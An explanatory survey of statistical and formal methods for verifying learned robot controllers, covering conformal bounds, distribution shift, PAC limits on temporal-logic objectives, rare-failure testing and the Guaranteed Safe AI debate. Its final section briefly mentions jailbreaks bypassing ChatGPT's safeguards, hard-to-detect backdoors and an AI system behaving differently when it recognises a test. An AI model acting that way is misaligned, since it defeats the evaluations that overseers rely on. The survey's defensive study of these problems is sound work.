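Calibration can also extend a proof about a model to the real system. Suppose exhaustive verification shows that a small two-variable model of the aisle never predicts a distance below 0.8 m. If held-out runs show that the model overestimates the smallest distance by at most 0.2 m with 95% probability, the real robot will stay at least 0.6 m away with the same probability. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues cites several methods of this kind, which combine reachability analysis of a neural surrogate with a conformal error bound.

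Measuring the error over the whole run avoids much of the difficulty with one-step errors. The measurement already includes any accumulated error, so the engineers don't need to know how fast errors grow. The error band in Wang and Zhu's VELM, by contrast, has no stated probability of covering the next transition.

Another type of surrogate predicts the robustness value directly from the start state. Xin Qin and colleagues calibrated such a surrogate with conformal inference in 2022. Once trained, it can check thousands of start states quickly, but each new formula requires a new surrogate, whereas a general trajectory predictor can be reused.

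Probably approximately correct (PAC) model checking fits the surrogate and its error band together. A solver looks for the coefficients that give the narrowest band containing every sampled run. "Approximately" means that a small share ε of new runs may fall outside the band, and "probably" means that this holds with confidence 1 − β over the samples. For convex problems, a standard result from scenario optimisation, the theory behind this approach, requires

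N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

samples, where d is the number of fitted quantities. With ten coefficients, one band width, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, N is 2,800. If engineers instead fit the surrogate first and calibrate it on separate runs, the same guarantee needs 299 calibration runs, however many parameters the surrogate has. For a neural network with millions of parameters, separate calibration is the only realistic choice of the two.

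### When conditions change

All of this assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. New runs may differ if the engineers calibrated in a simulator or if the warehouse has since hired seasonal staff.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume that the old and new distributions differ by at most ε, measured by an f-divergence such as total variation distance. To allow for this difference, they take a higher quantile of the calibration errors. For total variation, their formula replaces 1 − δ with 1 − δ + ε.

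One experiment added random noise to a recorded F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. The estimated distribution shift was 0.142, and the target coverage was 80%. With 2,000 calibration runs, correcting for the shift meant using the 1,885th smallest error as the bound instead of the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached 80% coverage only with this correction. The methods that bound each state or predicate reached it with or without the correction because they were already conservative.

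No finite bound is possible if ε is as large as δ. A 95% bound can fail on at most 5% of runs, and a shift of 5% could make that many new runs worse than anything in the calibration set. A world model with a one-step error of 0.001 can differ from reality by 0.095 over 100 steps. If engineers know nothing else about its error, calibrating on its rollouts alone can't give a 95% bound for the real robot.

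The main objection is that ε has to be estimated. Zhao and colleagues did this by drawing runs from both distributions and comparing the two sets of prediction errors. Using the errors helps because they can't shift by more than the trajectories do, and a single number per run is easier to compare. But engineers who already have runs from the new conditions can calibrate on those directly. Nineteen runs are enough for a finite 95% bound, whereas a reliable estimate of ε would usually take many more.

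The paper describes its estimate as a way to validate the method and suggests treating ε as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. Before deployment, engineers could raise ε until the monitor no longer clears a typical run. That would show how large a shift the result can tolerate, although someone would still have to judge whether the real shift is smaller.

### Reweighting old runs

If engineers know how the mix of situations has changed, they can correct for it more precisely. Suppose crowded aisles made up 10% of the calibration runs but make up 30% of current ones. Each crowded calibration run then gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each other run gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The bound becomes a weighted quantile of the errors. With 100 calibration runs, the unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to about 69.

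Weighting the calibration runs assumes covariate shift, in which situations become more or less frequent but the outcome in any given situation has the same distribution as before. Moving from a simulator to the real world usually breaks that assumption, because the same situation can lead to a different outcome. Weighting also can't help with a situation missing from the calibration runs, such as a crossing forklift, because there is no run to give more weight to.

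In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply weighting to a related task, learning STL formulas that classify trajectories, for instance as normal or anomalous in naval surveillance data. Their software adapts each formula with a small set of trajectories from the new conditions, then computes weighted conformal bounds. The weights are ratios of probability densities, which the software estimates from the distances between neighbouring trajectories.

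The coverage guarantee assumes the true ratios, but the software uses estimates and clips them to a fixed range. The weighted quantile as printed also omits the new trajectory's weight, which the underlying theorem requires. In the experiments, weighted and ordinary conformal prediction gave nearly the same results. Wang and colleagues suggest that adapting the formula had already brought the two distributions close. If so, the experiments give little evidence that weighting corrects a large shift.

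A third approach, adaptive conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the shift and adjusts the bound after each outcome. It lowers δ after a miss, which makes the next bound more cautious, and raises it slightly after a success. For a target of 95%, one miss cancels the effect of 19 successes. The long-run share of misses then approaches 5% even if conditions keep changing. But the method guarantees nothing about any particular run, and it can respond to misses only after they happen.

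### A shield for a reinforcement-learning controller

Calibrated predictions can also change a controller's actions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) trains a controller to set the throttle of a simulated F-16. The specification requires the aircraft's airspeed to stay within a few percent of a target during the last seconds of a one-minute run.

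They then added a shield that considers a range of throttle settings at each step. For each setting, a linear model predicts the airspeed up to six steps ahead, and the shield computes the worst robustness value within the calibrated error. It chooses a setting that keeps this value positive or, if none does, the one with the highest value. The comparison also included a simpler shield, which only limits how fast the throttle can change. Each controller had 20 runs per condition:

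| Condition | Required accuracy | No shield (% satisfied) | Simple shield (% satisfied) | Conformal shield (% satisfied) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 5% for 10 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild disturbance | 4% for 8 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate disturbance | 3% for 6 s | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Strong disturbance | 2% for 5 s | 60 | 75 | 95 |

Under strong disturbance, the conformal shield satisfied the specification in 19 of 20 runs, the simple shield in 15 and the unshielded controller in 12. The conformal shield's gain over no shield is probably real, but 20 runs are too few to show that it is better than the simple shield. Under nominal conditions, the conformal shield took 6.3 s to settle at a new target speed, compared with 2.3 s without a shield.

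The paper claims that conformal monitoring gives a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, but its set-up doesn't support this. Beirami and Islam calibrated the predictor on the unshielded controller's runs under nominal conditions, then used it with a shield that changes the actions and under disturbances that change the aircraft's response. The calibrated error also covers only 70% of single-step predictions, which guarantees nothing about six steps in a row. The shield's success may come mostly from looking ahead. A version with the same predictor but no calibrated margin would have tested this.

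### Steering a diffusion controller

*Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) uses a world model to influence a controller while it is still choosing its actions. A diffusion controller starts with a random sequence of actions and removes the noise in small steps. It can learn several ways of doing a task from varied demonstrations, but the user normally can't choose which one it uses.

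At each step, a separately trained world model predicts where the current action sequence would lead. The software computes the STL robustness value of that prediction and that value's gradient with respect to the actions, then adjusts the actions to raise the value. The controller needs no retraining, and the user can write a new formula at any time. Earlier methods required a controller that generates future states along with its actions, and many controllers don't.

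The test task was to pick up a can in simulation and drop it into a box, with the rule that the can must never tilt by more than 5 degrees. Over 50 runs, guidance reduced the share of runs that broke the rule from 84% to 4% and the average tilt from 8.5 to 1.9 degrees. The robot completed the task every time. Generating several action sequences and picking the one with the best predicted robustness hardly helped, and 82% of runs still broke the rule. Apparently, ordinary samples were seldom good enough for choosing among them to help much.

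With two violations in 50 runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the violation probability is 0.5% to 13.7%. The method has no calibrated margin, so an error in the world model can cause the robot to violate a specification that it was predicted to satisfy. Engineers could subtract a conformal bound from the predicted robustness. They would have to calibrate the bound on guided runs, because guidance leads the robot into different situations and favours actions that the model overrates.

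The formula also covers only the short period that the world model predicts, usually the length of one action sequence. This is enough for "keep the can upright", which the software can check separately for each sequence, but not for "visit the depot before returning to the dock" if the trip takes several minutes. Zoellner and colleagues propose training a model to predict the next state of the specification's automaton instead of the next state of the environment. Such a model could skip the details of the journey and predict only whether the current action leads towards the depot, but they have not yet built it.

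## What passing rollouts cannot establish

Suppose 2,995 rollouts of the delivery robot all satisfy the warehouse requirement. An engineer who concludes from this that the robot is safe relies on seven premises:

1. The software read the predicates correctly in every rollout.
2. The world model behaves like the real warehouse.
3. The rollouts start from the mix of situations that the robot will meet at work.
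4. A robot that meets the requirement up to the horizon will go on meeting it afterwards.
5. Any failure frequent enough to matter would have appeared in 2,995 rollouts.
6. The engineer did not choose this controller because it passed these rollouts.
7. The requirement covers every serious harm the robot could do.

The vanished worker, the forklifts missing from the model and the seasonal staff show how the predicates, the model or the mix of situations can be wrong. The premises about horizon, rarity, selection and completeness can be false even if the world model is perfect.

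### Beyond the horizon

A short rollout will rarely distinguish a robot that never comes within half a metre of a worker from one with a fault that brings it too close with a probability, p, of one in a million at each half-second step. Over the five steps of the example rollout, the faulty robot passes 99.9995% of the time. Over unlimited time, the probability of "always at least half a metre away" is 1 for the sound robot and 0 for the faulty one, because (1 − p)^T shrinks towards zero as the number of steps T grows, for any p above zero.

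Engineers who watch for three million steps, or about 17 days, have a 95% chance of seeing this fault. To have the same chance of seeing a fault a thousand times rarer, they would need to watch for 47 years. However many steps they choose, a fault could be rare enough for them to miss it.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee in every environment if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. The guarantee applies to an algorithm that learns a controller from sampled transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the controller's satisfaction probability must be within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers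 of states and actions, but it may not depend on the environment's transition probabilities. Neither G(distance ≥ 0.5 m) nor "eventually reach the depot" is finitary, so neither allows this guarantee in every environment.

The proof uses two environments in which a robot waits at a junction and can signal left or right. In the first environment, each left signal opens the way to the depot with probability p, and each right signal sends the robot into a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the robot stays where it is. The second environment is the same, but with left and right swapped. In either environment, a robot that always gives the correct signal reaches the depot with probability 1.

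If N samples show only a robot that stays put, the learner can't tell which environment it is in. No controller is close to optimal in both, so in at least one of them the learner succeeds at most half the time. Such uninformative data occur with probability at least (1 − p)^N. The allowed error δ must therefore be at least half of that, which gives

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The number of samples grows without limit as p approaches zero.

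The argument applies to every formula that is not finitary, because each has a trajectory that would settle the verdict if it repeated forever, but a single event can reverse that verdict at any time. Under the distance rule, for example, a robot could stay 2 m away and then come within 0.4 m at some unknown step.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p shrank, the algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal controller 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential, although their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p.

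The theorem is about finding a controller, but the same problem arises when checking an existing one. Kueffner and colleagues point out that finite samples cannot rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability. Therefore, without more information about the system, no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee on the probability of ever reaching a state.

An engineer with a learned world model can inspect its transition probabilities as well as its rollouts. If the model's noise is bounded, an inductive invariant may even prove that the robot stays safe forever. This rarely helps with Gaussian noise. If every state leads to an unsafe distance with at least some fixed positive probability, then the probability of staying safe forever in the model is 0 for every controller.

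### Bounded formulas, known probabilities and discounting

The simplest way around the theorem is to put a time limit on the formula. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of the field, describes bounded properties as enough for many practical applications. For example, a warehouse robot works in shifts and eventually wears out, so its safety guarantee doesn't need to hold forever.

The time limit still has to match the period the claim covers. If a robot meets workers 200 times a day and violates the requirement in one encounter in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in a day is 18%. To have a 99.9% chance of a day without a violation, the robot can violate the requirement in only about one encounter in 200,000. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes about 600,000 rollouts without a violation, compared with 2,995 to support a 99.9% chance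 for a single encounter.

A second option is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, use this minimum to decide when a run has entered a set of states it will never leave. Suppose a run has been moving back and forth between two states, and every possible transition has probability at least 0.01. If one of the states had an exit, the chance of missing it 500 times would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. After about 500 visits to each state, the software can therefore stop the run with 99% confidence that it is trapped, and judge whether its infinite continuation would satisfy the specification. Since a run may linger in several sets of states before it reaches one it can't leave, the algorithm requires more visits each time the candidate set changes.

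An earlier method required a number of steps that grew exponentially with the number of states. The new one works without knowing how many states there are or which transitions exist between them. But it counts repeat visits to states, so it suits a model with a manageable number of them, such as a finite abstraction of the aisle. A model like Dreamer has so many possible codes that it might never visit the same one twice.

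*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces the minimum probability with a recurrence time, the number of steps within which a run will, with probability at least 1 − ε, have visited every state of some inescapable set twice. Engineers who know this time can judge each run by the set in which it ends, and the number of samples grows only polynomially. If they know only the minimum transition probability, the paper gives an upper limit on the recurrence time, but even for ten states, with a minimum probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that limit is about 740 billion steps.

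*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) objects that such parameters are typically unknown. This is a serious problem for safety because the minimum probability has to account for the rarest event possible in the warehouse. An engineer who could confidently state it would already know most of what the test was supposed to reveal. Even engineers who know the minimum probability may not get a useful result in the time available. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm that drops the fixed precision ε and returns the best ε it can reach within a time budget, but that ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

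Discounted logics avoid the problem by giving distant events less weight. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani et al., 2023) studies a version in which "always safe" has the value 1 if the run never fails and 1 − λⁿ if it first fails at step n, where λ is below 1. With λ = 0.99, the robot that never fails scores 1, and the one with the one-in-a-million fault scores 0.9999 on average. The fault hardly affects the value, so a learner that overlooks it is still close to optimal, and a PAC guarantee becomes possible.

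A discounted score doesn't really answer the original question, because a collision after 1,000 steps barely lowers it, even though that is little more than eight minutes into the shift. Discounting can also give credit for meeting an impossible requirement. No run can satisfy "always safe and eventually unsafe", yet a robot that waits 69 steps before breaking the rule scores about 0.5. Engineers can give late collisions more weight by moving λ closer to 1, but learning then takes more samples. For a safety requirement, a bounded formula seems better, because its time limit is explicit and a late collision within that limit counts as much as an early one.

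### Rare failures and test miles

The classic calculation of how much testing a rare failure demands comes from the American research organisation RAND. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

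n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers would take at least 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Less severe harm is much easier to measure, and a few million miles would be enough for injuries. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

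Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence of safety before release, and that some uncertainty might remain with any method. Safer cars are harder to verify by test-driving because they fail less often.

Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports over 220 million up to March, so the fleet added roughly 50 million miles in three months. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies that the fleet had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

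The comparison depends on the benchmark, which Waymo derives from police reports and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Minor human crashes often go unreported, and Waymo corrects for this only in its figure for injuries of any severity. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would result in about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million miles required.

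Waymo says it judges whether its cars are ready for the road through a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. It calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and does not present mileage as its reason for deploying the cars. This fits RAND's conclusion, but anyone who wants to know whether the next version is safe has to assess the argument as well as the record of earlier versions.

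At 25 miles per hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. Ten thousand copies of a world model running in real time could simulate that in six and a half weeks, and importance sampling and splitting can reduce the number of miles needed. But how often a rare event occurs in the model depends largely on the model's assumptions. The simulated miles would therefore give a precise estimate of the event's frequency in the model, which may differ from its frequency on real roads.

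A more promising reply is to divide the failure into parts that are common enough to test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that fail independently. If the robot's controller overlooks a worker in one encounter in a thousand, and a separate laser-triggered brake fails equally often, both fail together only once in a million encounters. Engineers can support each one-in-a-thousand limit with about 3,000 tests without a failure, but they would need about three million to support the one-in-a-million limit directly.

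Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one in ten of the controller's failures happens in thick dust, which also blinds the laser. The controller and the laser then fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times the rate that multiplying gives. Separate tests would not reveal this, so engineers have to look for shared causes.

### Controllers chosen because they passed

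A controller that violates the requirement in 3% of rollouts passes 100 rollouts in a row with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. If a team trains and tests 100 such controllers, about five will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. The team can then truthfully report a controller with 100 passes out of 100. That result would normally put the violation probability below 3% at 95% confidence, but this bound is valid only if the team did not pick the controller for its result.

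The other candidates determine how misleading the result is. If five of the 100 controllers never fail and the other 95 fail 3% of the time, all five good controllers and, on average, about 4.5 bad ones pass, so almost half of the controllers with perfect records are bad. If the batch had no good controllers, every controller with a perfect record would be bad.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the candidates. With 100 controllers and an overall allowance of 5%, each test may wrongly approve a bad controller at most 0.05% of the time. The correction works even if the team tests all the controllers on the same start states, because it doesn't require independent tests. But every candidate must pass a stricter test, which takes more testing.

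The other remedy is a fresh test set. The team uses one set of rollouts to choose a controller, then tests only that controller on new rollouts. The choice can't have favoured luck in rollouts that did not yet exist, so the ordinary calculation applies. For the warehouse operator's limit of 0.001, with 100 rollouts per candidate for the initial choice, the two remedies need these numbers of rollouts:

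| Candidates | Corrected test, per candidate | Corrected tests, total | Choice plus fresh test, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5,296 | 52,960 | 3,995 |
| 100 | 7,598 | 759,800 | 12,995 |
| 1,000 | 9,899 | 9,899,000 | 102,995 |

The fresh test needs far fewer rollouts, but it can reject the chosen controller. If the team then retrains and tries again, it is selecting again, this time among attempts. If five controllers sit exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing its one test, there is a 23% chance that at least one is approved. The team can keep the total chance to at most 5% by halving the chance allowed at each attempt, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. The first attempt then takes 3,688 rollouts without a violation, and each later attempt takes about 693 more than the one before.

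A controller that keeps learning after deployment has no final version to test. If it changed every night, the thirtieth test on this schedule would need 23,779 rollouts. Delgrange similarly criticises training first and verifying afterwards as brittle when the environment or the goals keep changing.

Developers need only computing time to generate new rollouts from a world model. New rollouts guard against a controller passing by luck, but not against one that exploits a flaw in the model, since they contain the same flaw. To guard against that, the team needs new recordings from the real warehouse, which are scarce. Each time developers adjust a controller after seeing its score on a set of recordings, that set becomes a little less reliable as an independent test. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them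 over time, so that developers have less chance to game them.

Teams can also choose the specification after seeing the results. In the cube-pushing experiment, the same runs scored very differently under two readings of one rule. Reporting the best result from several formulas creates the same problem as reporting the best result from several controllers. Teams can prevent this with no extra work by fixing the formula, the thresholds and the measurement before the first rollout.

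### Harms that no predicate names

The warehouse requirement mentions only the distance to the worker and the robot's speed. A robot can satisfy it while knocking a box off a high shelf onto someone three metres away, or while parked in front of a fire exit. Two trajectories with the same distances and speeds always get the same verdict, so neither checking more rollouts against the requirement nor proving that it holds would reveal these hazards.

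Song and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the system meet the needs of users and society. Rollouts that satisfy a formula are evidence that the system meets its specification, but validation is needed to determine whether the formula leaves out a falling box.

The best reply is to specify what the robot may do and forbid everything else. "The robot touches nothing except the floor and its own load" rules out the falling box without naming boxes or shelves. A more general prohibition covers more unforeseen harms but also forbids more useful work. A robot would violate this rule by pushing open a swing door, and each exception that engineers add could permit a harm the rule had excluded. The rule still allows the robot to block the fire exit, because a parked robot touches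 nothing except the floor.

Reviewers can also watch a random sample of rollouts without checking them against a formula. If they see nothing alarming in 299 of them, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the model's rollouts contain a harm they would have noticed. This limit is modest and covers only harms that the model can generate and reviewers can recognise, but watching samples is one of the few ways to estimate how often harms occur that nobody has named in advance.

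### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI want developers to provide quantitative guarantees instead of relying on tests alone. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that even thorough testing can miss serious faults. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that their systems are safe above some level of risk.

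They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, though materials, inspection and building codes also improved. Bridges are also a favourable case, because engineers can calculate how a beam carries a load and limit the traffic on it. No theory predicts as precisely what people will do around a robot, let alone how a society will respond to a powerful AI system.

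Andrew Dickson made this objection in 2024, arguing that formal proofs give guarantees about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model in the detail a proof would need. The gap between a proof and a real warehouse is a small example of the first point. The second is illustrated by proofs about neural dynamics, which involve two to five variables, far fewer than are needed to describe a city.

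Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this in the original paper. A world model need not be accurate in every detail if it errs on the side of caution. To prove that a robot keeps its distance from a worker, engineers may only need to assume a top speed for the worker and allow for every path possible within that limit, without predicting which one the worker will take. Dalrymple and colleagues also stress that testing relies on strong assumptions, above all that the test inputs resemble those met in use. The assumptions behind a model-based guarantee are at least written down, so critics can challenge them.

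This reply works well for an aisle but much less well for harms that have no simple physical limit. A cautious model of how people might respond to persuasive text would have to allow almost any response, so no useful system could pass. The paper concedes that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise, and that specifications for open-ended tasks tend to differ substantially from what their writers meant. It suggests using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. This reduces the dependence on any single formula, but verification would still miss a harm that all of them omit.

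So far the evidence favours the narrow version of the approach, in which engineers prove a few physical properties in a restricted setting. It does not yet include such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach.

*The Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, and it deals mainly with general-purpose systems. Several supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, helped write it, so it is not an independent assessment of their proposal. It lists verification among its research priorities but states that present science "does not fully cover all risks". It also describes quantitative risk assessment as an open problem and says better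 measurement could reduce the large safety margins developers would otherwise need.
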